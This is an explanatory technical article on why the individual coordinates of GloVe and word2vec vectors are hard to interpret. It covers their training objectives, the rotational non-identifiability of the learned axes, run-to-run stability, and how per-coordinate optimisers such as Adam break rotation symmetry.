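# GloVe and word2vec as baselines for interpretability: why the coordinates of dense word vectors are hard to read

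## What GloVe and word2vec are, and what reading a coordinate means

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. Two methods for making word embeddings became standard in the mid-2010s. A team at Google released word2vec in 2013, and Stanford University followed with GloVe (short for Global Vectors) in 2014. Both use a large body of plain text, with no dictionary or human labels, and give every word a vector of the same length, most often 300 numbers. Researchers call these embeddings static because a word keeps the same vector in every sentence. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (Tufino, 2025) gives the example of *mole*, which has one vector for the animal, the chemist's unit and the mark on the skin.

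Whole GloVe and word2vec vectors are good at showing which words are similar, but people can seldom tell what a single number in a vector, such as the 117th, measures. Papers that propose more readable representations therefore tend to use GloVe and word2vec as the baselines to beat. To judge those comparisons, readers need some idea of where the numbers come from and what "reading" one involves.

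### How words get their vectors

The starting idea is older than either method. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Tufino puts it in terms of probabilities: if $P(a \mid c)$ is the probability that word $a$ appears near word $c$, then $a$ and $b$ are similar in meaning when $P(a \mid c) \approx P(b \mid c)$ for every $c$. (Read strictly, this also demands that $a$ and $b$ be equally common, so it is a sketch more than a definition.)

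word2vec contains two algorithms. Continuous bag-of-words, or CBOW, predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. The best-known version of skip-gram comes from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Take a text of $T$ words and a window of a few words on either side of each, and let $D$ be the list of all pairs $(m,n)$ in which word $n$ falls inside the window around a middle word $m$. Training maximises the average log probability of the neighbours given the middle word:

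$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(m,n)\in D}\log p(n\mid m)$$

To compute $p$, the model gives every word $w$ two vectors, an "input" vector $g_w$ for its appearances in the middle and an "output" vector $h_w$ for its appearances as a neighbour. The probability of finding word $n$ near word $m$ is

$$p(n\mid m)=\frac{e^{h_n^{\top}g_m}}{\sum_{r}e^{h_r^{\top}g_m}}$$

where $h_n^{\top}g_m$ is the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. In the denominator $r$ runs over the whole vocabulary, from a hundred thousand to ten million words, which makes it far too slow to compute at every step. Mikolov and colleagues therefore put a cheaper expression, negative sampling, in place of each $\log p(n\mid m)$:

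$$\log\sigma(h_n^{\top}g_m)+k\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim Q}\big[\log\sigma(-h_r^{\top}g_m)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $k$ is the number of random "noise" words $r$ drawn from the distribution $Q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The best $Q$ that Mikolov and colleagues found was word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words somewhat more likely to be drawn than their frequency alone would. They suggest a $k$ of 5 to 20 for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.

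Suppose *Paris* appears near *France* in the training text. In a single training step, the program adjusts the output vector of *Paris* and the input vector of *France* to raise their dot product. It then draws $k$ random words and adjusts their output vectors, and the input vector of *France* again, to lower those dot products. *Spain* shares many neighbours with *France*, so over billions of steps the input vectors of the two countries move towards similar positions. Nothing in the procedure sets what the first number in a vector, or the 117th, should mean.

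GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts by going through the text once to fill a table $X$, whose entry $X_{ij}$ counts how often word $j$ occurs in the context of word $i$. The context usually extends ten words to each side, and a pair of words $d$ places apart adds $1/d$ to the count. Dividing $X_{ij}$ by the row total $X_i$ gives the probability $P_{ij}=X_{ij}/X_i$ that a word in the context of word $i$ is word $j$.

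Their motivating example compares *ice* with *steam*. *Solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratios are 1.36 and 0.96. Ratios of probabilities thus separate the informative context words from the rest, and Pennington and colleagues wanted those ratios to appear as differences between vectors. If $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $\tilde w_k$ a separate context vector of word $k$, the requirement is

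$$(w_i-w_j)^{\top}\tilde w_k=\log\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

Setting $w_i^{\top}\tilde w_k=\log P_{ik}=\log X_{ik}-\log X_i$ satisfies it. The term $\log X_i$ does not depend on $k$, so a single number per word, the bias $b_i$, can absorb it, and a second bias $\tilde b_k$ puts words and contexts on an equal footing. That leaves $w_i^{\top}\tilde w_k+b_i+\tilde b_k=\log X_{ik}$. With only a few hundred numbers per word no set of vectors can match every count exactly, so GloVe minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over a vocabulary of $V$ words:

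$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i^{\top}\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The weight $f(x)$ equals $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 for all others. Rare and noisy pairs therefore get little weight, and very common pairs cannot dominate the sum. Since $f(0)=0$, training skips the pairs of words that never occur together, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table.

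Both methods learn two vectors per word. The word2vec tool saves the input vectors and discards the output vectors. Pennington and colleagues publish the sum of the two, $w_i+\tilde w_i$, which gave slightly better results in their tests.

Word2vec learns by predicting words and GloVe by fitting co-occurrence counts, but the two methods fit nearly the same quantity. Hillebrand, Biesner and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Topic Extraction and Word Embedding Learning using row-stochastic DEDICOM*, recall an earlier result that word2vec's training amounts to factorising a table of pointwise mutual information, that is, finding vectors whose dot products reproduce it. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) compares the two objectives. Skip-gram with negative sampling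 fits this logarithm minus a constant, and GloVe fits it up to the per-word biases. In both objectives the vectors enter only through dot products, which matters a good deal for reading the axes.

### Coordinates, directions and cosines

A vector of 300 numbers fixes a point in a space with 300 axes. Each number is a coordinate, the point's position along one axis. (Many papers say "dimension" for the coordinate and the axis alike.) The usual measure of likeness between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$, which is the dot product after correction for length:

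$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{300}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It depends on all 300 coordinates. If two words have a cosine of 0.9, and each vector has length one, the 300 products $u_i v_i$ add up to 0.9 and average 0.003 each. A strong similarity between words can therefore come from many small contributions, none of which stands out.

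A direction is any line through the space. A word's position along a direction is the dot product of its vector with a vector of length one that points that way. A coordinate is the special case in which the second vector has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The space has 300 coordinates but infinitely many directions, and a recognisable quantity, such as size or grammatical number, could in principle lie along any of them.

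### The two files that became the reference

Most papers that use these vectors as a baseline rely on ready-made files. The Stanford NLP Group trained the GloVe file, GloVe 6B, on 6 billion tokens (running words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia and the Gigaword collection of newswire. It covers 400,000 lower-case words, in versions with 50, 100, 200 or 300 coordinates per word. The file released with Google's *word2vec* tool was trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. It has 300 coordinates for each of 3 million words and phrases, with *New_York* as a single entry.

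The Google News vectors were trained with CBOW, rather than the skip-gram a reader of the 2013 paper would expect, according to the first author's post about the release, which Cultural Cartography quotes. The post gives a window of five words and three noise words for each real one. CBOW with negative sampling has the same two sets of vectors and the same function $\sigma$ as skip-gram, but it predicts the middle word and replaces $g_m$ with the average of the neighbours' input vectors.

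The files are probably so widely used as baselines largely because they are convenient. They came out early, they are free, and common software loads them with a line or two of code. NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, includes a cut-down copy of the Google News vectors with 43,981 common words, as its *Sample usage for gensim* shows. Researchers also keep using the files because earlier work did. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) built the more readable vectors in *SPINE* from the 300-coordinate versions of both files, so anyone who wants to compare a new method with theirs has good reason to start from the same versions.

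In July 2025 the Stanford group released retrained GloVe vectors to replace older ones that lacked *covid* and some 700,000 other words. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained one set on 11.9 billion tokens from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia and the Gigaword newswire collection, with Gigaword counted twice, and another on a 220-billion-token sample of web pages, books and Reddit posts. On a standard set of analogy questions, the old and new 300-coordinate vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire score 71.7 and 71.8 per cent. The new ones agree less well with human ratings of word similarity, and on one benchmark the rank correlation fell from 0.544 to 0.486. They are slightly more useful to a program that finds the names of people and places in news from 2023.

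The release does not seem to have displaced the old files. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, still used GloVe 6B and Google News word2vec as the static baseline for judging claims about large language models, though one paper is thin evidence about a whole field. The choice of file may matter little for how readable the coordinates are. Carlson and colleagues kept the GloVe objective, the optimiser and the settings of $f$, so whatever in that recipe makes the old coordinates hard to read also affects the new ones. They evaluated vocabulary, analogies, similarity and name recognition, but not single coordinates.

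### Reading one coordinate

Reading a coordinate means sorting the vocabulary by that coordinate and looking for what the top-ranked words have in common. If the top words were *algebra, theorem, equation, proof*, a person would call it a mathematics coordinate and expect any word with a high value to be related to mathematics.

Subramanian and colleagues went through this exercise with three words, *mathematics*, *remote* and *internet*, in a vocabulary of about 17,000 frequent words. For each word they picked out the coordinates where its value was largest in absolute terms, ignoring the sign. For each of those coordinates they then listed the words with the largest absolute values. In the GloVe vectors, the three strongest coordinates of *mathematics* gave these lists:

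- intelligence, government, foreign, security
- kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational
- robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses

The word2vec vectors did no better. One of their strongest coordinates for *mathematics* had *leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info* and *booker* at the top.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the top words do not form coherent groups. That is fair for *robes* and *tito*, but less fair for *intelligence, government, foreign, security*, which are easy to label. However, that label has nothing to do with mathematics, and the same coordinate is also among the strongest for *internet*. Similarly, the coordinate with *kashmir* and *algorithms* is among the strongest for *remote*. A coordinate can therefore be hard to read because its top words share no theme, or because their theme does not explain why the word under study scores so high.

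Ranking words by absolute value also makes GloVe look somewhat worse than it is. GloVe coordinates can be positive or negative, with large positive and large negative values at opposite ends of the axis, and this ranking puts words from both ends in one list. *Algorithms* and *computational* might well lie at one end and *kashmir* at the other, in which case each end would be less muddled than the combined list. SPINE's coordinates run from 0 to 1, so its lists don't have this problem. But this mixing cannot be the main reason GloVe's coordinates are hard to read, since in a larger test human judges could pick out a planted odd word on them hardly more often than by guessing.

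A word's nearest neighbours are easier to interpret than its coordinates. In the 50-coordinate version of GloVe 6B, the textbook chapter *Word Similarity and Analogy*, from Dive into Deep Learning, finds that the closest words to *beautiful* are *lovely*, *gorgeous* and *wonderful*, with cosines of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.83. The closest to *chip* are *chips*, *intel* and *electronics*. In the Google News vectors, the closest to *university* are *universities*, *faculty* and *undergraduate*. Tufino trained small word2vec models on an excerpt from Wikipedia, and in the CBOW version the closest words to *physics* were *mechanics*, *chemistry* and *mathematics*, in that order. Subramanian and colleagues also say that neighbouring words in the original GloVe and word2vec spaces form coherent groups.

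The differences between vectors are also structured. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting *Spain* from *Madrid* and adding *France* gives a point closer to *Paris* than to any other word. The method sometimes fails, and when scoring such questions they excluded the question's own words from the possible answers, which makes the task easier. Even so, a 300-coordinate GloVe model gets more than 70 per cent of nearly 20,000 analogies right, with the whole vocabulary to choose from.

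Subramanian and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting readable coordinates. A classifier that takes word vectors often ends in a layer that multiplies each coordinate by a weight, and a large weight on the 117th coordinate explains a prediction only if someone knows what that coordinate stands for. Hillebrand and colleagues add that an ordinary word vector carries information only in relation to other vectors, so one can see words move closer together or further apart over the years without being able to say in what respect a single word has changed. Both arguments are about usefulness, and neither implies that the information is missing from the vectors.

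The number of coordinates can hardly be the only reason they are hard to interpret, though Hillebrand and colleagues say it makes interpreting them impossible. SPINE vectors have 1,000 coordinates, more than three times as many, and one of their strongest for *mathematics* has *theorem, mathematical, mathematician* and *equations* at the top. Having more coordinates makes them tedious to go through, but it doesn't explain why *kashmir* appears next to *algorithms*.

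The cosine between two GloVe vectors is a sum over coordinates, and it tracks meaning well enough to place *lovely* beside *beautiful*. Yet the individual coordinates seldom correspond to anything a person can name. An explanation has to account for both facts, so it can't be that the vectors hold no readable content, because their neighbours show that they do.

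## Why the training objective leaves the axes undetermined

The objectives of GloVe and word2vec use the word vectors only in dot products, so for any set of vectors that training produces, infinitely many other sets with quite different coordinates fit the text equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the objective determines it uniquely. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) proves in a few lines that word vectors are not identifiable.

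### Only the products count

The word vectors can be arranged as the columns of a matrix $V$, with $d$ rows (300 in the standard files) and one column per word. The context vectors can be arranged as the rows of a second matrix $U$. The product $UV$ then contains the dot product of every context vector with every word vector.

For skip-gram with negative sampling, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this table should contain. They collected all the terms of the objective that involve one word $w$ and one context word $c$. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the separate counts, $|D|$ for the number of pairs in the whole text and $x$ for the dot product of the two vectors. If noise words are drawn in proportion to their frequency, a small simplification, the pair contributes

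$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The first term rewards a large $x$ and the second a small one. The maximum lies where the derivative is zero, that is, where $\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, the solution is

$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

which is the pointwise mutual information of the pair minus a constant. The counts thus settle the best value of each dot product, and the formula places no condition on the two vectors beyond that.

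A few hundred coordinates are too few to match all these values at once. On 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with $k=1$, Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors missed the optimal value of the objective by 29.4 per cent with 500 coordinates and by 7.4 per cent with 1,000. Training can therefore only approximate the values, and it gives frequent pairs more weight than rare ones. But it is still fitting the entries of $UV$, and the same holds for GloVe.

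Now take any invertible $d\times d$ matrix $C$. Replace $V$ by $CV$ and $U$ by $UC^{-1}$, and leave GloVe's biases as they are. Then

$$(UC^{-1})(CV)=U(C^{-1}C)V=UV$$

Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves their dot products unchanged, so every term of the GloVe and skip-gram objectives is unchanged too. The same is true of CBOW, which produced the Google News vectors, because averaging the transformed vectors gives the same result as transforming their average. For 300-dimensional vectors, the matrix has 90,000 entries, and every choice of entries that makes it invertible gives the same objective value.

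### Stretching and turning

Different choices of $C$ do very different things to the vectors. Take four words with two coordinates each, so that the first coordinate stands for royalty and the second for food:

| Word | Original vector | First coordinate times ten | Turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| queen | (0.9, 0.1) | (9, 0.1) | (0.71, −0.57) |
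| bread | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| cheese | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0.9) | (0.71, 0.57) |

The third column stretches the first axis of the word vectors by a factor of ten. Dividing the first coordinate of the context vectors by ten keeps the model's predictions the same, but the similarities between words change. The cosine of *cheese* and *bread* falls from 0.99 to 0.67, while that of *cheese* and *queen* rises from 0.22 to 0.75, so the nearest neighbour of *cheese* is now *queen*. Sorting the words by either coordinate still gives the same order as before, with *king* and *queen* at the top for the first coordinate and *bread* and *cheese* at the top for the second.

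The last column is a rotation. A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^{\top}Q=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so for any two vectors

$$(Qu)^{\top}(Qv)=u^{\top}Q^{\top}Qv=u^{\top}v$$

The dot product of *king* and *queen* was 0.9 before the rotation and is still $0.5+0.4=0.9$ after it. For *queen* and *cheese*, it was $0.09+0.09=0.18$ and is now $0.50-0.32=0.18$. The rotation preserves every length and cosine but changes what the coordinates mean. The first coordinate is now 0.71 for all four words, so sorting by it can't separate them. Sorting by the second puts food at the top and royalty at the bottom. The two groups are as distinct as before, but a reader who looked only at the first coordinate would conclude that the vectors don't distinguish them.

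Stretching the axes by different amounts changes the cosine similarities between words but keeps their order on each coordinate, while a rotation keeps the similarities and changes the order. Any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation and an upper triangular matrix (one with zeros below the diagonal), and Carrington and colleagues use this to count how many of the matrix's free parameters affect the cosines. With 300 coordinates, there are 90,000 parameters. Rotations account for 44,850 and a uniform change of scale, which also keeps all cosines, accounts for one. The other 45,149 change the cosines.

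Carrington and colleagues also tested this second freedom on the public 300-coordinate GloVe and Google News word2vec vectors. They multiplied the vectors by random diagonal or triangular matrices, 1,000 of each kind for each test, and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Agreement with the ratings varied widely, and the original GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range, though some random versions beat them. Searching for the best stretch of each axis raised the word2vec vectors' rank correlation with the ratings from 0.700 to 0.797 on one test set, WordSim-353, and the GloVe vectors' from 0.371 to 0.560 on another, SimLex-999.

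Those gains are overstated because the search fitted 300 stretch factors to the same few hundred word pairs used to compute the score. Carrington and colleagues themselves say that practical use would require cross-validation. They also note that GloVe's published vectors, each the sum of a word vector and a context vector, need not be optimal for GloVe's objective. A tenfold stretch multiplies one part by ten and divides the other by ten, so the new sum is not a stretched copy of the old one. Stretching the published vectors therefore produces vectors that may fit the text less well. Rotations avoid this problem because they rotate both parts, and so their sum, in the same way.

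### Why training leaves mainly the rotation

Cosines are fairly similar from one run to the next because of how gradient descent changes the two matrices together. They would differ greatly if training picked at random among all the equivalent solutions.

Treat the objective as a loss to minimise, and let $G$ be the table of its derivatives, one for each dot product in $UV$. By the chain rule the gradient is $GV^{\top}$ for $U$ and $U^{\top}G$ for $V$. If the steps are very small, training follows

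$$\frac{dU}{dt}=-GV^{\top},\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=-U^{\top}G$$

and the product rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(U^{\top}U\big)=-\big(U^{\top}GV^{\top}+VG^{\top}U\big)=\frac{d}{dt}\big(VV^{\top}\big)$$

The two $d\times d$ matrices $U^{\top}U$ and $VV^{\top}$ change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. Training starts from small random numbers, so this difference starts tiny and stays tiny while the vectors grow. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, describes this conservation law as the centre of the theory of factored models. The law goes back to work such as *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018), and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) applies it to word embeddings.

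Two matrices with $U^{\top}U=VV^{\top}$ are called balanced. The diagonal entries of $VV^{\top}$ are the sums of squares of each coordinate over all words, and those of $U^{\top}U$ are the same sums over all contexts. The tenfold stretch multiplies the first word sum by 100 and divides the matching context sum by 100, so the pair is no longer balanced. A transformation $C$ preserves balance only if $PSP=S$, where $P=C^{\top}C$ and $S$ is the common value of $U^{\top}U$ and $VV^{\top}$ before the transformation. When $S$ is invertible, the only positive definite solution is $P=I$, so $C$ must be a rotation.

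Real training follows the law only approximately. A step of finite size $\eta$ adds an error of order $\eta^2$, and GloVe's optimiser scales the step of each coordinate separately, which breaks the symmetry behind the argument. A penalty on the squared lengths of the vectors can also enforce the balance. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that this penalty also leaves the rotation undetermined, because rotating a vector does not change its length.

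Under plain gradient descent, the random starting values determine the vectors' final orientation. Singh shows that rotating the starting values of both matrices rotates the gradients with them at every step, so the run ends at the rotated solution. If the starting values are drawn with no preferred direction, every final orientation is equally likely.

With some approximation it is even possible to write down the end point. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replace word2vec's loss by its fourth-order approximation near zero and solve the training exactly. The solution performs much like word2vec on downstream tasks. *Symmetry in language statistics* builds on this result and measures the association of words $i$ and $j$ by

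$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of the pair and $P_i$ that of the single word. This is close to pointwise mutual information but always lies between −2 and 2. Let $\Phi_d$ hold the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms, and $\Lambda_d$ those eigenvalues. If the word and context matrices start out matched, the trained word vectors are

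$$V=Q\,|\Lambda_d|^{1/2}\,\Phi_d^{\top}$$

for some rotation $Q$. Everything to the right of $Q$ comes from the text. It determines every cosine, and $Q$ determines which mixtures of the eigenvectors appear as coordinate 1, coordinate 2 and so on.

A model has a privileged basis when something in the model or its training singles out one set of axes. A rule that treats coordinates one at a time can create such a basis. SPINE, for example, keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1, and most rotations would push some of them outside that range. The skip-gram and GloVe objectives contain no such rule. Without a privileged basis, coordinate 117 is just the 117th axis of whatever orientation the training run produced.

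### One axis among 300

In the four-word example, an unlucky rotation still left one of the two coordinates readable. Readable coordinates are much less likely in 300 dimensions.

Suppose the vectors contain a direction for size, with large things at one end and small things at the other. A unit vector $a$ along this direction has 300 coordinates, its loadings on the axes, which satisfy $a_1^2+\dots+a_{300}^2=1$. If the direction is oriented at random, each square averages $1/300$, so a typical loading is $1/\sqrt{300}\approx0.058$. The angle between the size direction and a typical axis is then about 87 degrees. Even the largest of the 300 loadings is usually only about 0.17.

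If we assume for simplicity that the words spread out equally in all directions, the correlation between a word's size and its value on an axis equals the loading. A typical coordinate then accounts for a three-hundredth of the variance in size, and the best one for about 3 per cent. Even on the best axis, about 97 per cent of the variance in words' values is unrelated to size. Reading an arbitrary axis is therefore like reading a random direction.

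The top-ranked words along a random direction can still look partly meaningful. Take two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$. If the first has value $z$ along a random direction, the second has value $cz$ on average. A coordinate that ranks *beautiful* very high will therefore probably rank its close neighbour *lovely* high as well. The resulting list should mix a few related words from one part of the vocabulary with a few from another, and *kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational* looks like such a list. One good list, such as *intelligence, government, foreign, security*, is also weak evidence that training gave that axis a meaning, since some random directions will produce good lists too.

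The proof shows only that the objective does not determine the axes. Something else in training may still move them towards readable directions, so experiments are needed to tell whether the coordinates of a particular file are readable.

### Axes that variance determines

An older method of making word vectors, singular value decomposition (SVD), does fix the axes. It writes a table $X$ as $A\Sigma B^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers in decreasing order. Keeping the first $d$ columns gives the best approximation to $X$ possible with $d$ coordinates. The first axis is the direction along which the words' squared coordinates have the largest sum. The second has the largest sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. If no two sums are equal, only the sign of each axis is undetermined.

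SVD gives this definite answer by adding a convention to the same kind of factorisation problem. Carrington and colleagues point out that the word vectors $\Sigma_d^{1-\alpha}B_d^{\top}$ fit the table equally well for every value of $\alpha$, provided the context vectors take the remaining power of $\Sigma_d$. Changing $\alpha$ stretches the axes without turning them, so it can change a word's neighbours but not the order of words on a coordinate. Levy and Goldberg found that $\alpha=1/2$, which splits $\Sigma_d$ evenly between words and contexts, worked much better on semantic tasks than giving all of it to the words, and said that the reason was theoretically unclear. Gradient training also tends towards balanced solutions like this even split, but with an arbitrary rotation that SVD does not add.

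Well-defined axes need not be meaningful ones, as the four words show. Along each of the original axes, royalty and food, their squared values add up to 1.82. Along the axes turned by 45 degrees the sums are 2.00 and 1.64. SVD therefore chooses the turned axes, and it puts first the coordinate on which all four words have the value 0.71. Every run on these four vectors will find that axis, up to its sign, and it will never tell anyone anything about the words. (Subtracting the average vector beforehand would remove this coordinate and promote the contrast between royalty and food, but in a large vocabulary the direction with the most variance can still be a mixture of several things.)

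*Symmetry in language statistics* gives an example from the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the model's internal vectors for the US states, the first component is high for states whose names are two tokens long, such as *West Virginia* and *New York*. That axis is easy to read, but it reflects how the tokenizer splits names rather than geography, the subject of the analysis.

Variance sometimes leads to axes that people can read. Karkada and colleagues found that their word2vec-like models learn perpendicular subspaces one after another, and that in models trained on Wikipedia, each of the top subspaces represents a recognisable topic. This is good evidence that the vectors contain some readable structure. The stored coordinates are still hard to read, because the rotation $Q$ spreads these topics over all 300 of them.

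### What repeated runs agree on

If orientation is largely a matter of chance, two runs on the same text should produce similar cosines between word vectors but different coordinates. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, examined this with more than 10,000 models from word2vec, GloVe and the related method fastText, trained on Wikipedia texts in seven languages. He reports that the vectors come out in a random orientation on every run. Directly comparing the vectors of *cat* from two runs is therefore meaningless.

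Rettenmeier compared quantities that rotation does not change. He ran word2vec 128 times on English Wikipedia, with the articles in a new order each time. The cosine similarity between *cat* and *dog* was 0.6805 in the first run, 0.6840 in the second, 0.6782 in the third and 0.6837 in the last. Scores on analogy questions were also steady, with a mean of 71.89 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.20.

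Many earlier studies had measured stability by checking how many of a word's nearest neighbours reappear in a second run. For *momentum*, eight of the ten nearest neighbours reappeared. Rettenmeier found that this overlap depends almost entirely on how crowded the neighbourhood is. Where many words are nearly tied for tenth place, small random changes can change which words make the list, even if the word's position has barely moved.

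Rettenmeier preferred the pairwise inner product loss, a measure from Yin and Shen's *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018). It measures how much the dot products between all pairs of words differ between two runs. Rotating a run's vectors doesn't change their dot products, so two runs that differ only by a rotation have a loss of zero. For word2vec on the reshuffled English articles, his version of the measure implies that the cosine of a typical pair of words changes by about 0.03 from one run to the next, so some of the disagreement between runs would remain after any rotation.

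To compare or average the vectors themselves, one first has to rotate one set to match the other. Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018), in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, give a formula for the rotation that brings two sets of vectors for the same vocabulary as close together as possible. The formula also works between methods, such as from GloVe to word2vec. Rettenmeier aligned his runs before averaging them to obtain more stable vectors. Without alignment, the average would mix coordinates that share an index but are otherwise unrelated.

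Ordinary training produces a single set of word vectors, while Bayesian statistics considers the whole range of vectors compatible with the text, each weighted by its probability (the posterior distribution). Yrjänäinen and colleagues drew samples from this distribution for skip-gram, with the usual assumption that the vectors are not too long. In a small simulation with ten words and two coordinates, the samples for a single word formed a ring around the origin. The simulated data roughly determined the vector's length but left its direction completely undetermined. With more coordinates, the ring becomes a spherical shell. Reversing the sign of every vector changes no dot product, so each coordinate of every word's vector averages exactly zero over the whole distribution, however much text there is.

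Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by holding $d$ of the context vectors fixed at values that form an invertible matrix. They prove that this makes all the remaining vectors identifiable without worsening the fit, since the restricted model can still produce every possible table of dot products. In practice, they train the model once as usual, freeze $d$ context vectors at their trained values, and then sample the rest. The sampled vectors can then be meaningfully averaged. On a set of film ratings, the averaged vectors predicted held-out data better than the single most probable set did, and the advantage was largest when there was little data.

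Once the $d$ vectors are frozen, coordinate 117 has a definite value for every word, with a margin of error. It is still no easier to name, because the frozen vectors got their orientation from an ordinary training run. The proof allows them to be set to any invertible matrix, including the identity matrix, in which each of the $d$ chosen context words has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. A word's 117th coordinate would then equal its dot product with the 117th context word, which measures how strongly the two are associated. That coordinate would be easy to interpret, and the model would fit the text exactly as well as before. However, this change generally takes more than a rotation, so it would alter the cosines between word vectors, and with them the neighbours that make the vectors useful.

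## What the optimiser and word frequency leave in the axes

Rotating the word and context vectors leaves the loss unchanged, but the optimiser's steps may still depend on the axes, because it updates the vectors one coordinate at a time. If they do, the final vectors may depend on the axes too. Word frequency can also affect the coordinates in ways that have little to do with meaning, because common and rare words end up in different parts of the space.

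### Optimisers that turn with the vectors

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the vectors. It is equivariant under rotation if a run that starts from rotated values stays an exact rotated copy of the original run at every step. Plain gradient descent has this property because, as noted earlier, the gradients rotate with the vectors. For a word vector $v$ with gradient $g$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the next step of the rotated run gives

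$$Qv-\eta\,Qg=Q(v-\eta g)$$

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small sample of the data, as long as both runs use the samples in the same order.

Many optimisers give each coordinate its own step size. AdaGrad, for example, keeps a running sum of each coordinate's squared gradients and divides the current gradient by the square root of that sum. If a vector with two coordinates has the gradient (4, 3) on the first step, AdaGrad divides 4 by 4 and 3 by 3, so the vector moves by $-\eta(1,1)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), AdaGrad moves the vector by $-\eta(1,0)$, which is $-\eta(0.8,0.6)$ in the original axes. The update therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though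 the loss and the gradient are the same.

Singh gives an exact criterion for rules that use only the current gradient. Put the gradients of all the word vectors in a table $\Gamma$ with a row for each word and a column for each coordinate. A rule is equivariant if and only if its update has the form

$$H(\Gamma\Gamma^{\top})\,\Gamma$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$. The entries of $\Gamma\Gamma^{\top}$ are dot products between the gradients of different words, and no rotation changes them. An equivariant rule may therefore take larger steps for some words than for others, but it has to treat all coordinates alike. It follows that applying one fixed non-linear function to every entry of $\Gamma$ always breaks the symmetry.

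Singh compared nine optimisers, some of which also use past gradients, on matrix sensing. The task was to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of its entries. The program learned two 40 × 40 factors whose product had to match the measurements, and infinitely many products do. The error below is the size of the difference between the recovered and hidden matrices, divided by the size of the hidden matrix and averaged over three runs.

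| Optimiser | Equivariant | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 |
| Adam with one shared scale | yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 |

The two groups do not overlap, even between single runs, but rotation explains only part of the gap. Singh also tested a version of Adam that shares one scale among the coordinates of each row, which makes it equivariant but still lets step sizes differ between rows. Its error was 0.461, so restoring the symmetry closed only about 30 per cent of the distance between Adam and its shared-scale version. The ordering is also less consistent elsewhere: Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five problem sizes, and signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

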